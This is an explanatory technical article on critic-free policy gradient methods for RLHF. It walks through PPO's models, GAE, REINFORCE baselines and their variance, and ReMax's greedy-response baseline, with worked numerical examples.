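# Critic-free policy gradient methods for reinforcement learning from human feedback in language models

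## The four models used in PPO fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge body of text, but a model that predicts text well does not necessarily follow instructions or give the answers users prefer. RLHF partly corrects this. People compare responses, a second network learns from their preferences to give responses a numerical score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that it tends to write higher-scoring responses.

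Early RLHF systems mostly fine-tuned language models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that its designers tested on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO fine-tuning uses four large models. One of them, the critic, only predicts how much reward the language model will earn. Critic-free methods remove the critic and compare each response's reward with a baseline computed from rewards, such as the average for several responses to the same prompt.

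With or without a critic, these are policy gradient methods. The policy, also known as the actor, is the language model in training, and the policy gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises its expected reward. Nobody can compute that direction exactly, since it averages over every response the model might write, so training estimates it from a sample:

ĝ = average over sampled tokens of Aₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

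Here yₜ is the t-th token of a response, sₜ is the prompt plus all the tokens before yₜ, and π(yₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave that token. The gradient term points in the direction that makes the token more probable. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better the token did than expected. It sets the sign and size of the update, so a token becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the field's algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

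### From demonstrations to a reward

RLHF normally has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used them to train InstructGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. In the second, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. The third stage was reinforcement learning with PPO on about 31,000 prompts without human labels.

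The first two stages need different data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wants help answering a professor's email about a late assignment. A demonstration contains one good answer, a polite apology with a new deadline. A preference example pairs that answer with a worse one, which advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it.

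For each such pair, training adjusts the reward model r to make this loss small:

−log σ( r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response) )

where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Behind the loss stands the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%.

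The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The zero point therefore has to be chosen by hand, and InstructGPT shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. A score of 3 means little by itself. To determine whether a response should become more likely, the training algorithm has to compare its score with a reference value, which the critic or a baseline that replaces it provides. The scores also inherit the noise in the human judgments behind them. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

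Some tasks don't need a reward model because a program can compare a final answer with the known one, run unit tests on code, or check a formal proof. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, reserve the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such checks. The reward is often 1 or 0. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) points out that somebody must supply a reference answer for every training prompt. Open-ended requests still need a learned reward model, because no program can check whether, for example, an apology to a professor strikes the right tone.

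### One training step

A PPO step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy generates a response to each, one token at a time, until it produces an end-of-sequence token. The other three models don't generate text, so each can then process a whole response in a single pass. The algorithm uses their outputs to compute an advantage for every token, then updates the policy using these advantages. It also updates the critic.

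| Model | What goes in | What comes out | Does training change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (actor) | The prompt and the tokens written so far | A probability for every possible next token | Yes |
| Reward model | The prompt and the complete response | One score | No |
| Reference model | The prompt and the complete response | The probability it would have given to each token | No |
| Critic (value model) | The prompt and a partial response | The total reward still to be expected | Yes |

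The reward model scores responses in place of human judges. Without it, people would have to rate new responses throughout the run, because the policy changes with each update and soon produces responses that nobody has labelled. The reward model stays frozen so that the policy has a fixed target.

Because the reward model is frozen after learning from a limited set of comparisons, a policy trained to raise the reward score can drift into text that scores well but is poorly written. To limit this drift, training penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is usually a copy of the policy taken right after supervised fine-tuning. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) call this penalty crucial because optimising the score without it makes the responses less coherent.

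The critic and the reward model both take in text and output a number, but the reward model scores a finished response, while the critic predicts, from any point in an unfinished one, the reward that the current policy will go on to receive. As the policy improves, the critic's earlier predictions become too low, so it has to keep learning. After each batch, it is trained by regression to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and targets computed from the rewards actually received. If the critic is removed and not replaced, the updates have to use raw rewards, and the gradient estimates vary widely from sample to sample.

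The critic can be a separate model or part of the policy. *Unlocking the Critic* describes it as a second network the size of the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as often being a value head, a small extra output layer attached to the policy. The InstructGPT team started its critic from a copy of the reward model. It used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable and gave a less suitable starting point for the critic. A separate, full-size critic uses the most memory of these designs because a network in training must store gradients and optimiser data as well as weights, unlike the frozen reward and reference models.

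### The reward, token by token

The reward that PPO maximises in RLHF combines the outputs of the reward model and the reference model:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The first term is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The logarithm in the formula equals this divergence when averaged over the policy's own responses. The coefficient β controls the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model and gives the score less influence. Zeng and colleagues state that, for a known reward function, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A response with zero probability under the reference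 model therefore keeps zero probability, whatever its score.

A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the separate tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which means that the penalty splits into one piece per token:

- for every token before the last, Rₜ = −β log[ π(yₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ|sₜ) ]
- for the last token, the same piece plus the whole of r(x,y)

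Suppose that β is 0.05 and that the policy gives some token a probability of 0.5 where the reference model gives it 0.25. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so the policy receives a penalty of about 0.035 for that token. If the probabilities were reversed, it would receive a reward of the same size. Before the end-of-sequence token, the policy receives only these small penalties and rewards, which measure its distance from the reference model and not the quality of the response. The reward for quality arrives once, with the end-of-sequence token. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) omit the penalty for simplicity and set the reward of every intermediate token to exactly zero.

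### The probability ratio and clipping

Generating responses is slow, so PPO uses each batch for several gradient steps. After the first of them the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO keeps track of the change with a ratio for each token,

ρₜ = π(yₜ|sₜ) / π_old(yₜ|sₜ)

where π_old is the policy as it stood when it wrote the batch. (This is a different model from π_ref. The reference model stays put for the whole run, and π_old moves on with every batch.) The objective that PPO maximises, averaged over tokens, is

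min( ρₜAₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · Aₜ )

in which the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1−ε to 1+ε with the nearest end of the range. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat from there on, so this token stops pushing. If its advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.08. The minimum in the formula handles the case where a step has gone the wrong way. Should the probability of a good token have slipped to 0.07, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, and its full gradient remains to pull the token back up. Clipping takes away the incentive to go further without building a wall: all tokens share the same parameters, and updates meant for other tokens can still carry this one past the limit.

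Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and trained policies on seven simulated robotics tasks, three times each. They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Policies trained with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because performance on one task collapsed. Clipping seems to matter much less when fine-tuning a language model that starts out strong. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it affected under 5% of the loss per batch on average, and that switching it off did no harm and perhaps helped slightly.

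### Generalized advantage estimation

That leaves the advantage itself. PPO computes it from the critic's predictions with a formula called generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out for simulated robots. Write V(sₜ) for the critic's prediction of the reward still to come just before token t. The building block is the change in outlook that one token brings:

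δₜ = Rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the critic expected 0.5 before a token and expects 0.7 after it, the token appears to have improved matters by 0.2. (The general formula also discounts later rewards by a factor γ. Ahmadian and colleagues describe the usual choice in RLHF as γ = 1, which means no discounting.) The advantage adds up these changes from the current token onwards and gives less weight to later ones, at a rate that the parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls:

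Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

A made-up response of four tokens illustrates the effect of λ. The example has no KL penalty, the final score is 1.0, and the critic's predictions before each of the four tokens are 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4. The changes δ are then 0.2, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, where the last is the actual score minus the final prediction.

With λ = 0, those four numbers are the advantages. The second token gets −0.4 and becomes less likely, only because the critic's prediction dropped after it. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and each advantage is the full remaining reward minus the critic's prediction at that point, which gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. The second token's advantage is now positive, so the token becomes more likely. With λ = 0.5, its advantage is −0.2.

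The second token may have been a mistake from which the response recovered, in which case λ = 0 reveals an error that the final score hides. Or the critic may have been wrong, in which case a small λ penalizes a good token. Bootstrapping means using the critic's predictions in place of rewards that have not yet arrived. It lowers the variance of the gradient estimate, meaning how widely the estimate scatters from sample to sample, because a prediction does not depend on chance variation in what the policy writes afterwards. But if the critic is inaccurate, bootstrapping also introduces bias, meaning that the estimate is wrong even on average. In their 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues considered bias more harmful than variance. Collecting more samples reduces variance but does not remove bias, and a biased algorithm can settle on a poor policy or fail to settle at all. At λ = 1 with no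 discounting, there is no bias from bootstrapping, however inaccurate the critic is, because the critic then serves only as a baseline.

GAE relies heavily on the critic for long responses, even when λ is close to 1. It is a weighted average of estimates that look one token ahead, two tokens ahead and so on, up to one that uses the full reward and no intermediate predictions. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight of that last estimate as λ raised to the power of one less than the number of remaining tokens. With λ = 0.95 and 200 tokens remaining, the weight is about 0.00004. The reward model's score therefore has almost no direct effect on the update for the first token of such a response. That update depends mostly on what the critic predicted a few tokens later, and the score affects it mainly through the critic's training.

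Ahmadian and colleagues varied how much PPO relies on the critic by setting λ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a set of dialogues labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward during training was highest at λ = 1, which uses the critic least, and fell with each lower value. This evidence is limited to one model and one dataset, and a better critic might have changed the order.

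### Why PPO has a critic at all

GAE's first big test was teaching simulated two- and four-legged robots to run. A robot gets some reward at every time step, but it has to act many times before the full consequences of one bad action appear. If it leans too far forward now and falls a second later, the total reward for the episode mixes the effect of the lean with the effects of every other action. Schulman and colleagues presented value functions, the critic's predictions, as the answer to this credit assignment problem because they estimate how good an action was before its delayed reward arrives. The frequent rewards also give the critic plenty of data to learn from throughout the episode. The policies in PPO's robot experiments were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and a second network of that size needs little extra memory or compute.

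Li and colleagues name two conditions under which a critic is useful. First, the same action can lead to different outcomes by chance, so a learned average makes better use of past experience than a single episode does. Second, episodes are slow to run, so a quick prediction saves waiting for the real result. Their example is the strategy game StarCraft II, where the environment adds noise, rewards arrive during play and a match can take an hour.

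Text generation has neither property to any great degree. When the policy picks a token, the next state is always the old text with that token added. The only randomness comes from the policy's own choices, since a frozen reward model always gives the same response the same score. Li and colleagues put the time to generate and score a response at no more than about 10 seconds for models below 7 billion parameters. The true return is therefore available quickly, as a single number at the end of the response.

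PPO kept its critic when it was applied to language models, and the critic grew to the size of the models whose rewards it had to predict. Wei and colleagues write that the open-source community has largely abandoned critics since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well without one, though they also see interest returning. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) write in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that a reliable critic could give every token its own advantage from just one response, but that the standard recipes for training critics are often unstable. In RLHF, the critic also has to learn these token-level estimates from scores that arrive only after the last token. This raises the question of what a critic can contribute that the rewards of one or a few extra responses to the same prompt could not.

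## How a baseline replaces the critic

When PPO runs with λ = 1, the critic only supplies a baseline, a number to subtract from the reward. Another source can supply this number without biasing the gradient, as long as the number does not depend on the response being judged. Williams (1992) proved this in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* for REINFORCE, the algorithm that the critic-free methods build on.

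### The REINFORCE estimator

For a given prompt x, the policy's expected reward is a sum over every response it could write, each reward weighted by the response's probability:

J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y)

A change in the policy's parameters changes the probabilities. The rewards stay as they are, because the reward model is frozen. The gradient is therefore

∇J = Σ ∇π(y|x) · r(x,y)

The sum has far too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Sampling does not help yet either, since a sample average can only estimate a sum in which each term carries the probability of its response, and here ∇π stands in that place. The remedy is a rule of calculus: the gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π equals π · ∇ log π. Substituting this gives

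∇J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y) ∇ log π(y|x) = E[ r(x,y) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

where E stands for the average over responses that the policy itself writes. One sampled response is now enough for an unbiased estimate. The algorithm scores the response, computes the gradient of its log-probability, and multiplies the two. It never has to differentiate the reward, so a unit test can supply the reward as easily as a neural network can.

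The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so REINFORCE is the general policy gradient formula with the same advantage, r(x,y), for every token. Williams covered this case in an episodic version of the algorithm, where a network acts for several time steps and receives a single reward at the end.

The KL penalty makes the full reward R(x,y) depend on the policy's parameters, because the penalty contains log π(y|x). Differentiating R therefore adds the term −β E[∇ log π(y|x)] to the gradient. This expectation is zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias, so the formula also holds with R in place of r.

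### Why a baseline does not bias the gradient

REINFORCE is an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The factor is the learning rate and the eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, so the baseline was part of the algorithm from the start:

ĝ = ( r(x,y) − b(x) ) ∇ log π(y|x)

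Subtracting b(x) changes the average of the estimates by E[b(x) ∇ log π(y|x)]. Since b(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, it can move outside the sum:

E[ b(x) ∇ log π(y|x) ] = b(x) Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = b(x) Σ ∇π(y|x) = b(x) ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0

The last steps use the fact that the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the policy cannot make all its responses more likely at once. If every response earned the same positive reward, each sampled response would still add a gradient term that raises its own probability, but these terms would average to zero over many samples. In a small batch they do not cancel, and the remainder is noise that a baseline can remove.

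To move b outside the sum, Williams requires the baseline to be independent of the output, given the input and the parameters. A running average of past rewards meets this condition if it excludes the current reward. The reward of a second response to the same prompt also meets it, because the policy samples the two responses independently. Applying the same proof to one token at a time shows that the baseline for token t can depend on the tokens before it, as a critic's prediction does.

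A baseline that uses the response's own reward varies with y, so it cannot be factored out of the sum, and its contribution to the expected gradient is generally not zero. In the extreme case b = r(x,y), every estimate is zero and the policy learns nothing. The effect is milder when the baseline is the average reward of a group of G responses that includes the one being judged. For this case, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give an expected estimate of (G−1)/G times the true gradient. With four responses, the expected estimate has the same direction as the true gradient but is a quarter smaller, which a higher learning rate could offset.

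Other kinds of dependence can also change the gradient's direction. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) predicts the expected reward with a linear model that takes in the policy's internal activations, some of them from the reasoning in a response. Using this prediction as the baseline for that same response would bias the gradient, so the method samples two responses per prompt and computes each one's baseline from the other's activations.

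The proof also fails if the algorithm divides each response's update by its length. As *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) points out, the baseline term then averages to b(x) times the gradient of the expected inverse length, which is generally not zero. A poor baseline can therefore bias the update as well as add noise. Suppose a policy can write a response of either 100 or 200 tokens, and both earn a reward of 1, so the true gradient is zero. With length division and no baseline, the average update favours the short response. With a baseline of 2, it favours the long one. Only a baseline of exactly 1 makes the average update zero.

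### A two-response example

In a simple example, a policy has one parameter and two possible responses to a prompt, each with a probability of one half. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. The reward model scores them 11 and 10. The first is slightly better, so the policy should shift slightly towards it, and the true gradient of the expected reward is 0.25.

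| Baseline | Estimate from the first response | Estimate from the second response | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | −5.0 | 0.25 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 21 | −5.0 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 27.6 |

Without a baseline, the gradient estimate is correct on average, but each individual estimate is far off. Every update makes the sampled response much more likely, even if it is the worse one. Reducing the typical error to the size of the gradient itself would require averaging over 441 samples. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5, the expected reward, eliminates this error. The first response did better than expected, so it becomes more likely, while the second did worse, so it becomes less likely. Both updates move the parameter by the same amount in the same direction.

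Nearly all of the variance comes from the 10 points that both responses share. Those points don't show which response is better, and in RLHF they may be an accident of training, since the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. InstructGPT's shift of the scores in effect subtracted the same baseline for every prompt. The last row of the table shows that a baseline far above the rewards does no better than no baseline.

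### The baseline with the lowest variance

The zero in the table is a feature of the tiny example. With many responses and billions of parameters some scatter always remains, and the best baseline is the one that minimises it. Add up the variances of the estimate over all parameters, and the total for one prompt is

E[ (r − b)² ‖∇ log π‖² ] − ‖∇J‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length (norm) of a vector. The second term does not depend on b. Setting the derivative of the first to zero gives

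b* = E[ r ‖∇ log π‖² ] / E[ ‖∇ log π‖² ]

This baseline is an average of the rewards, weighted by each response's squared gradient norm. An error in the advantage distorts the update more when the response has a large gradient, so the baseline should lie closer to that response's reward.

Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derived the squared-gradient condition and recovered from it an older result by Peter Dayan for choices between two actions. Their main theorem concerns tasks that run indefinitely, for which the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as discounting disappears. In a test on a three-state system, the best value rose from about 0.6 times the average reward under heavy discounting to almost exactly the average under very light discounting. The theorem works because most rewards in such a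 task arrive long after any given action and hardly depend on it. It does not carry over to a language model that receives a single score, because that score depends on the whole response.

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the popular average-reward baseline can be suboptimal, and worked out the price of missing the optimum. Any other constant b adds

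E[ ‖∇ log π‖² ] · (b − b*)²

to the variance. In the two-response example this comes to 0.25 · (b − 10.5)², which reproduces the last column of the table. Because the cost grows with the square of the error, a rough baseline already does most of the work. The policy could, for instance, write one extra response and use its reward, 10 or 11, as the baseline for the first. That baseline always misses 10.5 by half a point, and the variance falls from 27.6 to about 0.06. Spending the extra response on a second estimate without a baseline, and averaging the two, would only halve the variance to 13.8. The gain is so large because the rewards sit so far from zero. With scores already centred near zero it would be much smaller.

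Hardly anyone uses b* itself to train language models. Training code normally sums the gradients over a whole batch, whereas b* requires the gradient norm of each response separately. Li and colleagues call it very impractical for this reason, and *DORA* (2026), a paper on a large-scale training system, reaches the same conclusion. The usual substitute is the expected reward, E[r], which is also what a perfectly trained critic would predict from the prompt. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) notes that this mean is widely used although it is not the optimal constant. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) rederives the weighted average for whole language-model responses, along with baselines that differ by token.

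How good the substitute is depends on how far rewards and gradient norms go together. The gap between the two baselines is

b* − E[r] = Cov( r, ‖∇ log π‖² ) / E[ ‖∇ log π‖² ]

in which Cov, the covariance, is zero if the two quantities are unrelated. Greensmith and colleagues accordingly call the expected reward a good choice when the two are nearly independent. Gong and colleagues are more cautious than many papers when they write that the expected reward is optimal "under suitable conditions".

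Pass-or-fail rewards can violate those conditions. Consider a policy that gives a correct response, with reward 1, 90% of the time and a wrong one, with reward 0, otherwise. In the simplest one-parameter policy, the log-probability gradients are 0.1 for the correct response and −0.9 for the wrong one, which has the larger gradient because it is rarer. The baseline that minimizes variance is then 0.1, far below the expected reward of 0.9. The gradient estimate has a variance of 0.0009 without a baseline and 0.0576, or 64 times as much, with the exact expected reward as the baseline. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *ABC*, use a similar two-action case to show that subtracting the exact expected reward increases variance once the chance of success exceeds two thirds.

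Li and colleagues prove a more general version for two responses with positive rewards r₁ > r₂. The expected reward lowers the variance if the probability of the better response is below

2/3 + r₂ / ( 3(r₁ − r₂) )

For rewards of 1 and 0, the limit is again two thirds. For 11 and 10 it is 4, which no probability can reach, so the expected reward always helps. It does harm only when the raw rewards are already close to the best baseline. It is unclear how much of this holds for a real language model, because in a two-way choice the probabilities completely determine the gradient norms, and Li and colleagues leave the general case to future work.

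### The argument for dropping the critic

Using the expected reward for a prompt as a baseline requires estimating it. PPO trains a network to do this. Li and colleagues argue that RLHF doesn't need the network because sampling is fast, transitions are deterministic, and each response receives one reward.

Because responses are quick to sample and transitions are deterministic, the algorithm can observe a response's exact reward instead of predicting it. That reward comes all at once, so Li and colleagues describe RLHF as close to a "single-stage" problem, in which training each prediction on the next one, as PPO does, may help little.

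The first property, fast generation, is the least certain to hold. Li and colleagues' estimate of at most about 10 seconds applied to models below 7 billion parameters. For reasoning models, Gong and colleagues write that generating responses uses most of the resources spent on training and can require an extremely large amount. For such models, an extra response is therefore no longer a quick substitute for a critic's prediction.

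Building on the third property, Ahmadian and colleagues treat the entire response as a single action and the prompt as the only state, whereas PPO treats every token as an action and every partial response as a state. Problems of this form are called contextual bandits, after the gambler who has to pick among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Here each possible response is a slot machine, and REINFORCE can handle the enormous number of them because it never has to list them all.

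Treating the whole response as a single action doesn't change the plain REINFORCE gradient, since the log-probability of the response is still the sum over its tokens. But each prompt now needs only one baseline, and the values of partial responses, which are most of what a critic has to learn, are no longer needed. The KL penalty is also handled differently. PPO with λ = 1 credits a token only with the penalties from that token onwards, whereas the single-action version credits every token with the total for the response. Both are unbiased, but the single-action version adds some noise because it includes penalties from earlier tokens, which the current token cannot affect.

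The drawback is that all tokens in a response share one advantage. If an apology to a professor is excellent except for one rude sentence, and it scores below the baseline, the update makes the excellent sentences less likely too. Other responses that contain similar sentences and score well should correct this over time, since the estimator is right on average. How many responses this takes depends on the estimator's variance, which the three properties do not determine.

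### The randomness that remains

The environment is deterministic, but as Li and colleagues point out, the policy's own choices are still random. Two responses to the same prompt can differ from the first word.

An identity that Pan and colleagues use shows where the scatter comes from. In a deterministic environment,

r(x,y) = V(x) + A(s₁,y₁) + A(s₂,y₂) + …

where V(x) is the expected reward for the prompt and each A is the true advantage of one token, meaning the change it brings in the expected reward. The four-token example from generalized advantage estimation has this form if the critic's predictions are exact: 1.0 = 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.6. A baseline that depends only on the prompt can cancel V(x). The token terms remain, and with the environment's luck out of the picture they account for all the differences between responses to one prompt.

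REINFORCE without a baseline also leaves V(x) in, and V(x) can be large. When Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the rewards in a single small batch of prompts and responses ranged from −14.25 to 7.25. After a full pass through the data, they still ranged from −8.125 to 7.56. The range is wide partly because prompts differ. A request for a short story about a best friend produces a very different distribution of scores from a question about the capital of New Zealand. A good answer to a prompt with generally low scores may earn −5, so plain REINFORCE makes it less likely, while a careless answer to a high-scoring prompt becomes more likely. No single constant can correct this for every prompt, so the baseline has to vary with x. Such a baseline removes only the differences between prompts, and the published ranges also include differences between responses to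 the same prompt.

Li and colleagues also compared training runs on the 1.3-billion-parameter model OPT, using a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Plain REINFORCE had much larger gradient norms than ReMax, their version with a baseline, and ended with lower rewards on test prompts. They plotted norms because measuring the variance would have required storing many full gradients. The norm is an imperfect substitute because it can be large when the estimates scatter or when the true gradient is large, and the true gradient may differ between runs that have reached different policies. The lower test rewards are better evidence that plain REINFORCE trained poorly.

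Ahmadian and colleagues are less worried about variance. They argue that after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a language model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its choices are far less random than the size of the vocabulary suggests. They attribute REINFORCE's bad reputation in text generation to its use with models that started from random or weak parameters. Li and colleagues argue instead that REINFORCE worked for small language models and that the policy's randomness became a problem at larger scale. Both papers cite the same 2016 work by Ranzato and colleagues, one as a failure of REINFORCE and the other as a success.

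Some later evidence supports the idea that stronger policies scatter less. Pan and colleagues trained a critic on about 8.2 million responses to mathematics questions from five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Letting the critic use token advantages as well as an overall value improved its predictions of the final reward, but the improvement was smaller for larger models. They think this is probably because larger models choose less randomly.

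Ahmadian and colleagues cite as support their own finding that PPO earned the highest reward at λ = 1. But PPO at λ = 1 still subtracts a learned baseline, so the result is evidence against bootstrapping and doesn't show whether a policy can be trained without a baseline. Their own version of REINFORCE also uses one. Both groups keep the unbiased estimator and subtract a baseline from the reward.

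### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose the policy samples four responses to one prompt, and the reward model gives 2.0 to response A, 1.0 to B, and 0.5 each to C and D. The policy also generates a greedy response by choosing the most probable token at every step, and the reward model gives it 1.5.

Plain REINFORCE would make all four sampled responses more likely, weighting A's gradient four times as heavily as C's or D's. If the reward model scored every response 3 points lower, the true gradient would be the same, but REINFORCE would make all four less likely, with the largest weights on C and D.

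The expected reward for the prompt would be a sensible number to subtract, but it is unknown. The observed rewards provide at least two estimates: 1.0, the average of the four samples, and 1.5, the reward of the greedy response. Subtracting either one makes A more likely and C and D less likely. Subtracting 1.5 also makes B less likely, while subtracting 1.0 does not push B's probability in either direction.

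## ReMax: the greedy response as baseline

ReMax uses the reward of the greedy response, 1.5 in this example, as its baseline. Li and colleagues released the algorithm in October 2023 and presented it at ICML in 2024. The name combines REINFORCE with argmax, the operator that picks the most probable token.

### The algorithm

For each prompt, the policy writes one sampled response and one greedy response. The reward model scores both, and the difference between the scores becomes the advantage of every token in the sampled response:

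```
for each prompt x:
    y     = sample(policy, x)     # draw each token at random
    y_max = greedy(policy, x)     # take the most probable token each time
    A     = reward(x, y) - reward(x, y_max)
    loss  = -A * log_prob(policy, x, y)
    take one gradient step on the policy to reduce the loss
```

Here log_prob is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in y. Real training code averages the loss over a batch of prompts before each gradient step. The greedy response only sets the baseline, and the policy never trains on it.

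In the four-response example, the advantage is 0.5 if the policy draws response A, −0.5 if it draws B, and −1.0 if it draws C or D. Each response's advantage is fixed because the baseline does not depend on which response is drawn. The advantages average −0.5, so most updates in this example make the sampled response less likely. Over many samples, the effect of this negative average on the gradient cancels out.

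ReMax has four fewer hyperparameters to tune than PPO. It has no critic, so it doesn't need a critic learning rate or the λ used in generalized advantage estimation. It also takes only one gradient step per batch, so the policy being updated is the one that generated the responses. ReMax therefore doesn't need a clipping range or a setting for how many times to reuse each batch.

ReMax keeps the reference model and the KL penalty. Li and colleagues tried two ways of applying the penalty. The first subtracts from each token's return the penalties from that token to the end of the response, as PPO does at λ = 1. The second subtracts only the token's own penalty. This is less noisy but ignores the token's effect on later penalties, so it does not follow the exact gradient of the penalised reward. Both worked on Llama 2, although the first needed a β of 0.01 instead of 0.1 to reach a comparable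 result.

### Why the greedy reward is a valid baseline

Subtracting the greedy reward adds no bias, because the greedy response depends only on the prompt and the policy's current parameters, not on the sampled response. The baseline changes as the parameters change, but the algorithm treats it as a constant when computing the gradient for each update.

The baseline can come from an unfinished response. To save time, Li and colleagues cut the greedy response off after 128 tokens instead of 256, and the policy received similar rewards on test prompts. With a limit of 64 tokens, it did much worse. A truncated response is still independent of the sampled one, so the gradient stays unbiased. The 64-token limit probably hurt because it raised the variance, since the score of a short fragment predicts the scores of full responses less accurately.

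The greedy reward adapts to each prompt, because when responses to a prompt generally score low, the greedy response probably will too. It also rises as the policy improves during training, so a sampled response then needs a higher reward to gain probability. Li and colleagues contrast this with two options that need less compute. Normalising the rewards before training does not account for the policy's improvement, and a running average of recent rewards does not adjust to different prompts.

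### Self-critical sequence training

The same baseline appeared seven years earlier in image captioning. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) trained networks to score well on CIDEr, an automatic measure that compares a caption with human-written ones. They subtracted the greedy caption's CIDEr score from that of a sampled caption, and gave the usual proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

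Their system raised the best CIDEr score on a public leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7, but that gain also reflects a new model design and the combination of four networks. A comparison that held the design fixed, with four runs per method, better isolates the baseline's effect. REINFORCE averaged 110.4 without a baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy baseline. Most of the improvement in this comparison therefore came from using any baseline, and the greedy one was slightly better than a trained network.

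Rennie and colleagues chose the greedy caption as the baseline because their system generated captions greedily when in use. A sampled caption therefore gained probability only if it scored higher than the one the system would have produced. This reason applies less well to chatbots, which often sample their answers, and Li and colleagues sampled when they evaluated their models. When a policy samples its answers, the greedy reward is useful mainly as an estimate of the expected reward.

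The captioning work also included a token-level version, in which the network completed the caption greedily from each word and the score of the completed caption served as the baseline for that word. This provides a baseline for each word, as a critic would, without needing a critic. However, it requires one extra completion per word and brought no significant further gain in captioning.

### The gap between the greedy reward and the average

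The greedy reward can differ from the expected reward by any amount. Greedy decoding may not even find the most probable response. Suppose the policy starts with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it chooses evenly among ten continuations, and after "No" it always continues the same way. The greedy response starts with "Yes" and has a probability of 6%, while the only response that starts with "No" has a probability of 40%.

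The four-response example can show what the gap costs. Assume that the four rewards are typical of the policy, so that its rewards have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.375, and that gradient norms are unrelated to rewards. The variance of the gradient estimate then rises and falls with the average squared advantage:

| Baseline | Average squared advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 1.375 |
| Reward of one other sampled response | 0.75 |
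| Greedy reward (1.5) | 0.625 |
| Expected reward (1.0) | 0.375 |

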